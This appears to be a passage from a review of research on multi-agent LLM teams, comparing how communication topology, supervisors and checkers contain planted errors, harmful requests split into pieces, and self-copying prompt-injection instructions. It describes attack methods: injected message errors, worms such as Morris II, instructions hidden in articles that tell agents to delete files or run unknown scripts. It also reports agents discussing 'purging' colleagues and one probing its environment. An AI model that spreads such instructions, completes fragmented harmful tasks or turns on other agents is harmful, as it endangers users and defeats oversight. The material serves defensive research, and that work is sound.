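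Comparing two of the graphs in this study isolates the effect of the number of links fairly well. The complete graph and the mesh used the same vote and order of discussion, but each agent heard four others in the complete graph and three in the mesh. With four biased answers, about 12 per cent of later decisions changed in the complete graph and 10 per cent in the mesh. With one to three biased answers, few decisions changed in either graph. Removing a quarter of the links therefore gave very little protection, though removing more might give more.

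### Ring, complete and hub-based graphs with newer models

Jamshidi repeated the comparison with 2026 models, with two agents running each of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The agents discussed 1,317 questions for five rounds, 817 from TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, and 500 from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The attacks planted false claims in one or two agents or corrupted the checker that verified claims. The scale-free graph in the table has a few heavily connected hubs.

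| Graph | False claims (%) | Growth in false claims, first to last round | Cascade size | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1 | 1.18 times | 2.1 | 84.2 |
| Complete | 12.6 | 1.37 times | 4.8 | 80.8 |
| Scale-free | 13.9 | 1.45 times | 5.6 | 79.5 |

These figures come from runs under attack and without Jamshidi's defence. The ring did best on every measure. In runs without an attack, false claims did not grow over the five rounds, so the study provides little evidence that sparse links are needed to protect against the models' own occasional mistakes.

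Some of these results are observations and others come from a formula. The percentages of false claims and correct answers are observations, based on answers the models wrote. Software split the answers into separate claims, and an automated checker judged each one. On a sample of 1,000 claims, the checker agreed with human judges 92.7 per cent of the time.

The passing of claims between agents was partly simulated. For each link, a program calculated a probability from the sender's confidence, the disagreement between the two agents and the structure of the graph. It then drew a random number to decide whether the receiver would see the message. Jamshidi's reproduction numbers are calculated from these probabilities, not from counts of agents that adopted a claim. Because the probability formula includes the structure of the graph, it may have produced some of the difference between the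 graphs. The percentages of false claims also depend on which messages the program let through.

Some of the reported counts also don't add up, so the direction of the results is more credible than their exact size. Six agents and five rounds should give 30 answers per question, but the reported total of 31,608 works out to 24. In runs with stronger attacks, the reported cascade size reaches 7.6, although the system has only six agents.

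In the same study, cutting the discussion from five rounds to one lowered the share of false claims from 11.8 to 8.2 per cent, about as much as switching from the complete graph to the ring. Jamshidi's defence checks claims, gives less weight to unreliable agents and isolates the worst. It lowered the complete graph's share to 7.3 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for the ring without the defence and 5.2 per cent for the ring with it. A firm that wants to keep its links therefore has other ways to reduce false claims, but sparse links and active checks also seem to work well together.

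### Whether discussion corrects a false premise

One argument for keeping links is that agents might correct each other's mistakes. Becker and colleagues tested this with teams of three agents that all tried to answer correctly. One, two or all three agents read a passage containing a relevant false statement. Each team used one of three openly available models and answered questions about common sense, facts or morality. The agents read each other's answers for at least three turns and then voted.

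The researchers compared each discussion with three independent answers from the same model, with the same number of answers based on the false passage. A majority vote decided between the three. This is in effect a team with no links, so the study compares the two extremes of density. (The comparison is not perfect, because the instructions given to the agents in a discussion also lowered accuracy somewhat on the factual questions.)

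When one of the three agents had read the false passage, discussion was never significantly better than a vote without discussion. On moral questions, it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models. Two agents that haven't read the passage can outvote the one that has, but if they talk to it first, it sometimes persuades them. Discussion may look robust simply because most of the agents never saw the falsehood.

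When two or three agents had read the false passage, discussion raised accuracy by up to 24 points over a vote without discussion for two of the models, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS. The third, Llama-3.3, improved on fewer tasks and got worse on the common-sense questions. Even with discussion, teams in which all three agents had read the passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not. Discussion therefore recovers part of the loss from a widely shared false premise but does not reliably correct it.

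An agent that disagreed with a misinformed colleague was no more likely to adopt its answer than that of any other colleague it disagreed with. But misinformed agents disagreed with their colleagues more often, so they had more chances to change their colleagues' answers. Colleagues adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, compared with at most 17 per cent when it spoke first. A firm might therefore let agents that read outside documents speak early, which requires no change to the links between agents.

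On the common-sense questions, true information spread better than false information. One correctly informed agent gave the team 48 to 81 per cent of the benefit that three gave, while one misinformed agent caused 25 to 28 per cent of the harm that three caused. The gap was smaller on factual questions and absent for one model. Where the gap exists, cutting links may block more true information than false information.

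A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage and then voted. It did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. The warning is easy to try before removing any links, but the debates used only passages that two other models had judged misleading. On two of the three sets of questions, the passages left out did between a third and a seventh as much harm to a single agent.

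Earlier research concentrated on deliberate manipulation. Becker and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues, *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, which examined how attackers can get agents to spread false or toxic knowledge through persuasion, and how such knowledge persists in the documents that agents later retrieve. Cutting links between agents would not stop it from spreading through those documents.

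### Separating links from distance and message volume

None of these studies fully separates the effect of the number of links from the effects of other factors that change with it. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, switching from the complete graph to the chain reduced the links from 15 to 5, increased the longest route from one hop to five, and cut the messages between agents in each round by two thirds. Any of these changes could have made errors less influential.

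An error's distance from the final decision probably matters, apart from the number of links. Chataigner and colleagues tested chains with a fixed number of links and introduced a biased answer at different points. Its effect generally faded as it passed through more agents, although not at every step. A tester can likewise move the forced error along the chain and report each position separately, because an average over all positions would hide a dangerous agent just before the final decision.

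Message volume needs a separate comparison. In a ring of six agents, each agent writes to two others, so the team sends 12 messages per round. The testers could limit each agent in a complete graph to writing to two randomly chosen colleagues per round. That team would also send 12 messages, but its routes would be shorter. If its answers flipped as rarely as the ring's, the cap on messages would explain the ring's advantage. This result would be expected if the early threshold that Niu and colleagues derived for fixed sending budgets also applied to final answers. If the ring still did better, the likely reason would be that its routes are fixed and longer.

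The teams and tasks are also narrower than those in most firms. The main comparisons used three to six agents and questions with a single correct answer. In *NetSafe*, the attacker lowered accuracy by an average of 18.2 per cent on factual statements but only 3.2 per cent on maths problems. An agent can redo a calculation, but it may have no way to check a fact it doesn't know.

Most importantly, the agents in these studies generally worked on the same question, so the honest ones could form their own opinions and contradict the agent that was wrong. In the financial team, however, only the filings agent reads competitors' filings. If it reports the wrong revenue figure, extra links among the other five agents give them more ways to repeat the figure but no independent evidence against it. The most informative test for this team is therefore to force a wrong figure from the filings agent,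 once with the usual division of work and once with a second agent that can read the same filing.

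## Testing whether a supervising agent contains errors and harmful requests

In most of the tests described so far, no agent had the job of checking the others. Firms often give one agent that job by arranging the team as a hierarchy, in which some agents assign, check or combine the work of others. This usually removes links between agents as well, so comparing the team before and after would not show whether the checker or the removal of links made it more robust.

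The test requires four versions of the team: a star and a complete graph, each with and without a checker. The tester introduces the same errors into all four and compares the final reports. Most published studies cover only part of this design, so readers have to combine their results.

### Faulty agents in chains, flat teams and hierarchies

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested teams of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents and reported an early result in favour of hierarchy that other researchers still cite. They made one agent in each team faulty in one of two ways. AutoTransform rewrites the agent's instructions so that it still does its job but adds errors the other agents are unlikely to notice. AutoInject leaves the instructions unchanged, intercepts the agent's messages and puts errors into part of each one, by default a fifth of the lines or sentences. AutoInject gives more control, because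 an agent told to make subtle errors sometimes makes none.

The researchers used six existing systems, two for each structure. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems with hidden traps, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two answers was better.

| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Average fall in performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | MAD, AgentVerse | Debater, solver | 5.5 |
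| Flat | CAMEL, SPP | Assistant, programmer | 10.5 |
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | Code engineer, coder | 23.7 |

The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing faults. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer. In MAD, for example, two debaters answer the same question and a judge chooses between them. If one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. In Self-collaboration, only one coder writes the program and passes it to a tester. The hierarchy therefore had a second agent producing answers as well as a supervisor, and a chain with two coders might have done much better.

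There are other reasons to doubt that links explain the ranking. The six systems had different instructions and between two and five agents each. Self-collaboration and SPP attempted only the coding task, where faults reduced performance most (by 22.6 per cent, against 4.7 per cent for translation). Depending on how the researchers weighted the averages, this could have made the linear and flat structures look worse. MAD sometimes improved when its messages contained injected errors, apparently because an obvious mistake made the agents recheck their work or broke up a repetitive debate. These improvements reduce the average fall for hierarchies. Huang and colleagues also give different figures for the hierarchy in their conclusion, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two methods, which cannot average to 5.5.

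Later studies have tested parts of this result without settling it. *ResMAS* (2026) found that a hierarchical team was more resilient than a centralized one when the agents had the same instructions, and that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. These findings support hierarchy but not sparsity. The ranking also depends on the type of failure. When Zhou and colleagues disrupted messages, the hierarchy completed 3.2 per cent of tasks, while a team with a spare route completed 53.0 per cent.

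### Adding a checker without removing links

Huang and colleagues ran a second experiment that gives better evidence about supervision because it left the existing links in place. They added a "Challenger", an instruction that lets each agent question the work it receives, and the "Inspector", the agent that reads and corrects messages. The table gives the percentage of coding problems that Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents, solved in each condition.

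| Added check | No faults | Faulty instructions (AutoTransform) | Faulty messages (AutoInject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Faulty instructions lowered the chain's performance by 32.9 percentage points, and the two checks together recovered 31.7 of them, or 96.4 per cent. The Challenger alone recovered 83 per cent of the loss from faulty instructions and 88 per cent of the loss from faulty messages. It did this without adding agents, links or hierarchy, so the chain's poor result in the first experiment was probably due largely to agents accepting whatever they received.

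Whether this kind of check works depends on what the checker examines. Huang and colleagues found that a code comment saying a bug had been fixed could lead agents in all six systems to accept code that was still wrong. Running the code is a more reliable check. Self-collaboration passed its programs through a compiler, and injected syntax errors had very little effect on it.

Xie and colleagues found that giving an agent the role of reviewer does not guarantee that it will catch an error. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent of each of six popular frameworks. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, even though some of these teams included reviewers or quality-assurance agents. A reviewer that reads only the other agents' messages may have no evidence against a notice that they all repeat.

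They then built a checker that does have such evidence. It intercepts each message, splits it into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It returns contradicted claims to the sender with the evidence against them. With some settings, it also looks up claims that it can neither confirm nor reject, and one setting limits this more resource-intensive step to the most influential agents, such as those that combine others' work. The checker kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs without removing any links between agents.

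Neither experiment compares these checks with removing links in the same team. Jamshidi's tests of rings and complete graphs made that comparison. In those tests, the checks reduced false claims more than the sparser graph did, and using both worked best.

### Coordinators, peers and workers that never communicate

Kim and colleagues come closest to the four-way comparison, but they measured only mistakes that agents made on their own, not planted errors. They ran 260 configurations, each combining a model, a team design and one of six sets of tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the independent, centralized and decentralized designs, as well as a hybrid that adds some links between workers to the centralized design.

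| Design | Who checks the work | Error amplification | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The agent itself | 1.0 | 0.466 |
| Independent | Nobody | 17.2 | 0.370 |
| Decentralized | Peers, through debate | 7.8 | 0.477 |
| Centralized | Orchestrator | 4.4 | 0.463 |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator and some peers | 5.1 | 0.452 |

The independent and centralized designs are both stars, and replacing a hub that checks nothing with an orchestrator lowers amplification from 17.2 to 4.4. Adding links between the workers while keeping the orchestrator raises it only to 5.1. On this measure, what the hub does matters far more than how many links the workers have. However, the orchestrator also divides up the task and can direct up to five rounds of work, so some of its advantage could come from better planning or second attempts. The table also has no dense team without checking, because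 the peers in the decentralized design challenge each other's answers.

Amplification estimates how much extra computing work results from failures of coordination between agents. It is a trace-level measure, meaning the researchers calculated it from records of how each run unfolded. A value of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a team could score high by wasting a great deal of effort and still get most answers right.

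Kim and colleagues also define a task-level measure, the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give a ratio of 1.18 for the independent team, which failed 63.0 per cent of tasks against 53.4 per cent for the single agent. The same calculation gives 1.01 for the centralized team and 0.98 for the decentralized one. The decentralized team therefore failed slightly fewer tasks than the centralized one, despite its higher amplification. The gap of 1.4 percentage points is probably too small to matter, since Kim and colleagues found that a similar gap between the centralized and hybrid designs was not statistically significant.

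The rate of factual errors also varied much less than amplification. Factual errors were 4.6 per cent more common in independent teams than with a single agent, and 22.7 per cent less common on average in designs with an orchestrator or debate. The reduction reached 31.4 per cent on financial analysis, where agents can check structured figures against each other.

The orchestrator was better than peers at keeping track of the whole task but no better at catching bad arithmetic. Independent teams left out facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent among peers and 8.3 per cent under an orchestrator. Numerical errors that build up through rounding or unit conversion occurred at a rate of 23.2 per cent in independent teams and 18.3 per cent in the other two. If the filings agent misreads thousands as millions, a supervising editor might be no more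 likely to notice than the analysis agent.

The researchers also fitted a regression to see which properties of a team predict its success. Once they controlled for other factors, such as the team's efficiency and the capability of its model, error amplification had no significant effect by itself (*p* = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's score had a significant negative effect, which suggests that amplification does more harm on tasks a single agent already handles well. The regression is a weak test, though, because the researchers used one amplification value for each of the five designs and applied it to all six sets of tasks. With only five values, it is hard to separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the designs.

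Supervision did not improve results on every type of task. On command-line tasks, the independent team succeeded 35.0 per cent of the time and the centralized team 27.8 per cent, although each configuration covered only 20 tasks. On routine office tasks, the peers scored 0.664 and the centralized team 0.621. The centralized team scored higher than the peers on financial analysis, but only by 0.631 to 0.609. The 4.4 figure is therefore weak evidence that a supervised team will give a firm more correct answers than a team of peers.

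### When the manager has nothing to verify

A supervisor can make work worse if it cannot tell whether its objections are right. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested this by changing a manager's authority while keeping the team's roles and links the same. The teams wrote business reports about 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. A researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager shared one record of the work. In the hierarchical version, the manager could reject a colleague's output and require a revision, up to twice per report, while in the flat version it could only comment.

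The hierarchical teams used 51.5 per cent more tokens, the units of text that firms pay for, than the flat teams. A panel of five language models rated their reports slightly lower for usefulness (4.62 out of 5 against 4.71) and lower for clarity. The writer's first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat team's reports, so the difference came from the revisions. Half of the revised drafts kept at least 88 per cent of the earlier text. Writers mostly softened their claims in response to the manager, and the finished reports contained 53 per cent more hedging words such as "may" and "could".

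The experiment has two weaknesses. The manager with authority read the whole record after each step, while the manager without it read only the latest output, so they differed in more than authority. Also, the two human raters who compared 20 pairs of reports disagreed with each other and showed no clear preference overall. The finding about hedging rests on word counts rather than the raters, but some of the added caution may have been justified.

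The manager also had almost nothing to correct, because every specification was right in 85 of the 86 reports. The study therefore shows that a manager's interventions have drawbacks for a firm even when there are no mistakes to find, but it doesn't show that authority fails when an agent is faulty.

Agachan and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagree about whether hierarchies do better work. Hierarchies did well on reading comprehension and short-answer questions, which a manager can check easily, while flat teams did well on common-sense and social reasoning, where it is harder to prove an answer wrong. For short reports like these, they advise against giving a manager the power to demand revisions. They say a failed check should trigger a revision instead, for example when a claim doesn't match its source or a section is missing.

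### Harmful requests that arrive in pieces

A team that catches factual errors may still carry out a request it should refuse. Hagag and colleagues gave teams harmful requests from a malicious user, such as writing a fraudulent email, and recorded whether the agents refused, started or finished the task. They used three existing benchmarks, in which agents control a web browser, write code or operate a desktop computer. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

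| Environment | Harmful tasks tested | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 100 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Code | 160 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| Desktop | 44 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

In this study's mesh, any of four specialists can hand work to any other. The star adds an orchestrator to the same four specialists. On browser tasks, the star completed more than four times as many harmful requests as the mesh, even though it has fewer links and a hub that reads everything. On code, the chain was by far the worst. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the mesh and the single agent on browser tasks could be. The desktop results are also uncertain, since the difference between 4.5 and 15.9 per cent is only five tasks.

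The likely reason is that an agent cannot recognise a harmful purpose if it sees only its own piece of the work. Each specialist in the star starts with an empty context and receives one instruction from the orchestrator, such as to fill in a field or click a button. Agents in the mesh can see the overall goal, so each has a chance to refuse. In the coding chain, the work passes from design to coding, review and testing, and a harmful request can look like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents.

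This explains why the specialists comply, but not why the orchestrator does, since it receives the whole request. On browser tasks, the single agent refused 75 per cent of harmful requests during planning, while the star with four specialists refused only 45 per cent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that orchestrators divide up tasks without checking whether they should be carried out. Delegation alone can't be the cause on browser tasks, because an orchestrator with a single general-purpose executor completed only 5 per cent of the harmful requests and refused at least 90 per cent during planning. But on code, even this simple delegation raised the completion rate from 9.4 to at least 14.4 per cent.

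The coding teams had a review agent and a testing agent. Their instructions covered whether the program worked, including its logic and required libraries, but did not mention harm. None of the agents had safety instructions, so every refusal came from the model's training. Hagag and colleagues also did not test a separate monitor or an orchestrator told to look for harm. Their results show that a hub that coordinates work does not automatically supervise its safety, but not how well a hub designed to do so would perform.

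To test whether a narrow view was the problem, Hagag and colleagues gave every agent the full history of the team's actions and reasoning.

| Environment | Star, private memory | Star, shared memory | Mesh, private memory | Mesh, shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.0 | 33.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Code | 17.5 | 23.8 | 20.6 | 15.0 |
| Desktop | 9.1 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 18.2 |

Shared memory never reduced harm in the star and reduced it in the mesh only on code. All the changes are small enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that shared memory made little difference. One possible reason is that specialists receive the history as a series of routine steps and are still instructed to carry out the next one, not to judge the history.

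Shared memory raised the mesh's success rate on harmless browser tasks from 81.0 to 97.6 per cent, the same as the star's rate with private memory. With GPT-4o on browser tasks, a firm could therefore have matched the star's performance with about a quarter of its completed harm by choosing the denser mesh and giving it shared memory. But shared memory would also give false claims another way to spread, so the best choice depends on which danger the firm is more worried about.

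The choice of model had at least as much effect as the topology. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of harmful browser tasks and 1.2 per cent of harmful coding tasks in any team. It completed more of the harmful desktop tasks, 11.4 per cent alone and between 6.8 and 15.9 per cent in teams. Agents can also do harm without completing a task, which completion rates don't count. In one browser team, GPT-5.4 completed only 3 per cent of the harmful tasks but took at least one harmful action in another 25 per cent.

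Models with weaker safety training were more sensitive to the topology, and the effect varied by model. Qwen3-VL completed 37 per cent of harmful browser tasks in the star and about 20 per cent in the chain and the mesh. Llama 70B completed 35 per cent in the star, 26 per cent in the chain and 36 per cent in the mesh. A firm that uses a cheaper model for its specialists therefore cannot rely on GPT-5.4's results or on the ranking of topologies found with GPT-4o.

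### When the hub itself fails

A supervisor can contain a worker's error only if it does not make the error itself. Xie and colleagues showed the worst case in star networks, where an error planted in the hub reached every agent. Huang and colleagues looked for a similar effect by comparing a faulty agent that gives instructions with a faulty agent that follows them. CAMEL solved 25.3 per cent of coding problems when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3 per cent when the following agent was. MetaGPT solved 22.0 and 26.8 per cent. Both systems did worse when the instructing agent was faulty, but with 164 problems, each difference could be due to chance.

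Hubs also fail without any attack. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traced failures in systems for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval. The usual cause was an orchestrator that lost track of the overall logic of a long task, rather than a lack of tools. Workers are badly placed to correct such a mistake because, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out, they generally cannot see the full task.

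*OrchestraBench* (2026) notes that when an orchestrator sends a task to the wrong agent, the team often still returns a plausible answer. Suppose the editing agent asks the news agent for a competitor's revenue when it should have asked the filings agent. The news agent returns a figure from a press article, and the report ends up with a rounded or outdated number, even though no agent lied and no message was lost.

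Putting the best available model in the hub may not solve this. Kim and colleagues tested models from three companies on web research tasks, pairing a stronger and a weaker model from the same company. For all three companies, the team did better when the stronger model did the research and the weaker one coordinated. With Claude models, for example, this arrangement scored 0.42 and the reverse scored 0.37. The differences were small, and the researchers measured completed tasks, not how many errors the hub caught. Still, a firm should test where its better model helps most before assuming it belongs in the hub.

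If a star of six agents loses its hub, the other five are isolated from one another. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, a 2026 study of self-organising teams, researchers removed a hub agent from a fully linked network of 32 agents, and the quality of the team's work recovered within one iteration. A firm using a star could get some of this resilience from a reserve supervisor, or from links that open only when the hub stops responding. It would have to count those links when estimating how far an error can spread.

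### What a supervisor must see and be able to do

A hub needs more than the agents' finished work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict that could easily occur in the financial team, in which one agent assumes that the financial year ends in December and another assumes March. Both return reasonable figures, and an orchestrator that sees only the figures cannot notice the conflict. The editing agent should therefore receive the source, period and units with each number.

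A supervising agent also needs evidence that does not come from the agent it is checking. In MAD, the judge had a second answer to compare. The financial team could let the editing agent open the original filing, or have a second agent read it independently. Asking the same model about the same text again would add less, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. For figures, a program that recalculates totals and compares units would probably be more reliable than either.

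To catch harmful requests, the supervisor has to see the user's original request and be explicitly told to judge its purpose before dividing it up. The GPT-4o orchestrators saw the request but were not told to do this. Because the orchestrator may misjudge a request, the specialists should also be able to ask what a step is for and refuse it. This would require giving them more information about the task, but not linking them to each other.

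The supervisor must then be able to stop a message before other agents use it. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step of a project, the team had produced an average of one round of work containing the error, compared with 3.9 rounds by the sixth step. A supervisor that reads only the final draft may have to send back most of the report and may no longer be able to tell which conclusions depended on the wrong figure.

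Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe a commercial system with most of these features, built by their company, Isotopes AI. It uses separate critics for plans, code and results. The team sets its criteria before the work starts, and a critic can reject any output that does not meet them. The company reports that, across 522 sessions with real customers, the system caught more than 90 per cent of errors before users saw them, at an overhead of 38.6 per cent. These figures are encouraging, but they come from the company that built the system, and it did not test the same agents without critics for comparison. Errors that neither the critics nor the users noticed would presumably be missing from the count.

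A firm can make that comparison with its own team by leaving every link in place and switching off the hub's checks. For the financial team, testers would make the filings agent report a wrong figure, then run the star both with the editing agent checking the figure against the filing and with it only joining the sections. If the wrong figure reaches the final report equally often in both cases, the supervisor is not containing the error. The testers should then make the editing agent itself introduce the same wrong figure, because there may be no other agent checking the supervisor's work.

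## Testing whether fewer links contain instructions that copy themselves

An agent that believes a wrong revenue figure passes it on only when its work calls for that figure. A self-copying instruction tells the agent to send it to others, so every agent that accepts it becomes a new sender, and one planted message can reach agents that its author cannot contact. Fewer links should help because the instruction then needs more hops to spread, and it can fail at each one. The most direct test, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, supports this, but it removed only one agent's links and used messages that had never needed to survive a second hop.

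### Four steps at every hop

Suppose someone hides a self-copying instruction in a press article that the financial team's news agent reads. To spread through the team, the instruction must pass four steps at each agent. The agent must read it, then accept it by acting on it instead of treating it as text to summarise. The instruction must then survive in the agent's memory or files, because many systems clear an agent's conversation between sessions. The agent must also send it to another agent.

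Topology directly affects reading and sending. An agent with no link to an affected agent never receives the message, and an affected agent can send only along the links it has. Whether an agent accepts the message depends mainly on its model and instructions, and whether the message survives depends on what the agent may write to its own files. Topology can still affect acceptance indirectly, for example when several agents repeat the same message to another.

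Papadopoulos and colleagues measured where the steps fail by having agents meet in pairs. Each agent could edit a file of standing instructions that the software shows the model at the start of every session. In each meeting, an affected agent and an unaffected one could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the conversation, leaving only the agents' files, and paired the newly affected agents with fresh partners. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of meetings.

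| Where the sender kept the instruction | Sender failed to pass it on | Recipient did not take it up | Recipient became affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, placed there by the researchers | 1 | 38 | 61 |
| Standing instructions, after catching it from another agent | 23 | 22 | 55 |
| Other files | 68 | 14 | 17 |

Agents that kept the instruction in other files passed it on in only about a third of meetings. At the start of the next session, they often overlooked or dismissed it. But 88 per cent of the agents that caught the instruction had copied it into their standing instructions. A firm that stops agents from editing that file would therefore interrupt the survival step without removing any links. The benefit might be smaller than the gap between 55 and 17 per cent suggests, since agents that chose another file may have been less convinced from the start.

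### Three demonstrations from 2024

Researchers first demonstrated this kind of spread in 2024. *Agent Smith*, by Gu and colleagues, claims in its title that a single image can jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast". Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, a worm that targets email assistants. Their abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, reports using it to send spam and extract personal data. Lee and Tiwari studied injections that spread between models in a multi-agent system, which they called Prompt Infection.

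According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, all three attacks spread through a shared memory that copied them, so removing message links alone would probably have done little to stop them. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds that earlier attacks such as Morris II travelled only one hop and stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email.

### Reaching a coding team through one agent

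Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether an idea could also spread by persuasion. They put six agents on a shared software project for 30 turns each. One agent started with instructions to hold a particular view and persuade the others of it. The views included a love of whales, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. In the "fully connected" team, this agent could write to all five colleagues. In the "separate" team, it could write to only one colleague, which could write to the rest.

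Adoption was much lower in the separate team. The view usually failed to reach the agents behind the intermediary, although it got through in some runs. Part of this drop is expected because two contacts in a row had to succeed. If each contact succeeded 55 per cent of the time, an agent behind the intermediary would have about a 30 per cent chance of adopting the view. The intermediary was probably also a weaker advocate than the original agent, because it had code to write, while the original agent could only send private messages and had no other task.

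The separate team may not have been sparse. If the other five agents could all still write to each other, the team kept 11 of its 15 possible links, and the four missing links all belonged to the agent where the idea started. The experiment is therefore evidence for distancing an exposed agent from the rest of the team, but it provides little evidence about removing links throughout the team.

The separation also depended on the affected agent having no access to files. The other agents shared a workspace where each could read what the others wrote. In a real firm, an agent that deals with the outside world could often save files to such a workspace, and could then bypass the intermediary.

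The scoring may have hidden some of the spread. An automated judge read each agent's memory file at the end of the run and scored it from 0 to 3, and only agents that scored 3 counted as affected. For whale welfare, an agent that only retold the story and passed it on scored 1, so it could spread the story without being counted.

Affected agents sometimes tried to change who listened to whom. In runs with the harmful views, agents based on Gemini 3 Flash often discussed converting, isolating or "purging" colleagues that had not joined them. Isolating or purging those colleagues would cut the links that might have brought a correction. More serious actions were rare. The probing of the computing environment in the AI supremacy run happened in only one of 20 runs.

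A more basic weakness is that the researchers had selected the messages for the fully connected team. Over about nine rounds, they kept the versions that won over the most agents there. The original agent could write to everyone in that team, so a message could score well even if no recipient repeated it. Unsurprisingly, such messages did badly when they had to go through an intermediary. A fairer comparison would put the same effort into selecting messages for each topology, since an attacker who knew a team had an intermediary would prepare for it.

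### Messages selected to survive several hops

In the paired meetings, researchers selected messages for spreading over more than one hop. Papadopoulos and colleagues first tried messages from the coding team unchanged. Those promoting AI supremacy and German dominance did not reach the first new agent, and the one about whales lasted only a few hops. The other three, on AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance, lasted ten hops, although the last agents showed little sign of holding the original view.

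The researchers then selected new messages in two-hop chains. Some carried their view mostly intact for ten hops. Others spread just as well, but their content changed. One message about AI welfare lost its position on AI rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds. Extra hops can therefore weaken a message's aim without slowing its copying, and agents on the far side of a large network may receive an aim that nobody chose.

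Instructions to perform an action survived copying better, because agents usually repeated them word for word. The researchers tested four, which told agents to write an advertisement to a file, secretly mark a programmer's files, delete a user's files or run a script from an unknown source. The infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. In a longer test, all four survived 20 hops. For two of them, some altered versions that emerged infected more agents than the original did, which suggests that the success rate can rise as an instruction spreads. Each comparison was based on 50 meetings, so small differences could be due to chance.

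These results do not show that an instruction can easily spread through a sparse team. In the 20-hop test, the researchers arranged 20 meetings at every hop, however few agents the previous hop had affected. With a success rate of 55 per cent, about 11 of the 20 recipients would carry the instruction forward each time, so it would almost never die out. In a real chain, where each agent passes work to a single successor, the same rate would give the instruction a 5 per cent chance of surviving five hops. The researchers had also selected the messages through a long search. Several attempts failed to find an instruction to reveal secrets that would spread among agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

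### How many contacts an instruction needs

According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, an instruction tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the probability that a contact leaves the recipient affected and ready to pass the instruction on. This threshold is equivalent to a reproduction number of one.

At a success rate of 55 per cent, the instruction tends to spread if each affected agent meets more than 1/*p*, or about 1.8, new agents on average. In a very large network where each affected agent meets one new agent, one original case leads to an average of 0.05 new cases at the fifth hop. The average rises to 1.6 if each meets two new agents and to 52 if each meets four. At a success rate of 17 per cent, each affected agent would have to meet six new agents before the instruction tended to spread.

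The rule works only if "others" means agents that are not yet affected. An agent in a ring has two neighbours, but one of them has usually just sent it the instruction, so only one is new. At 55 per cent, the instruction therefore tends to die out in a ring, even though each agent has more than 1.8 neighbours.

In a team of six, the instruction soon runs out of new agents to reach, so the total number it reaches is a more useful measure. The table shows how many of the other five agents become affected on average. It assumes that each affected agent gets one chance to affect each agent it is linked to, and that these attempts succeed or fail independently.

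| Topology | Where the instruction starts | 55% success per contact | 17% success per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | At one end | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Star | Outer agent | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Star | Hub | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Ring | Any agent | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Complete graph | Any agent | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Complete graph of five, plus one agent with a single link | The agent with a single link | 2.5 | 0.3 |

If the instruction had a 55 per cent chance of crossing each link, it would reach all six agents in 89 per cent of cases in the complete graph and 16 per cent in the ring. In the ring, it would still reach two agents besides the first, on average. The arrangement in the last row, which resembles the separate coding team, limits the spread nearly as well as the ring despite having 11 links instead of six. If the financial firm is confident that an attack would come through the news agent, it could give that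 agent only one link and let the others communicate freely. This would not help if the attack came through the filings agent.

The attack's success rate matters at least as much as the topology. A complete graph with a 17 per cent success rate loses fewer agents than a ring with a 55 per cent rate. If the rate is lower because the copied instruction is stored outside the standing instructions, locking the file that holds the standing instructions could protect the financial team better than removing nine links.

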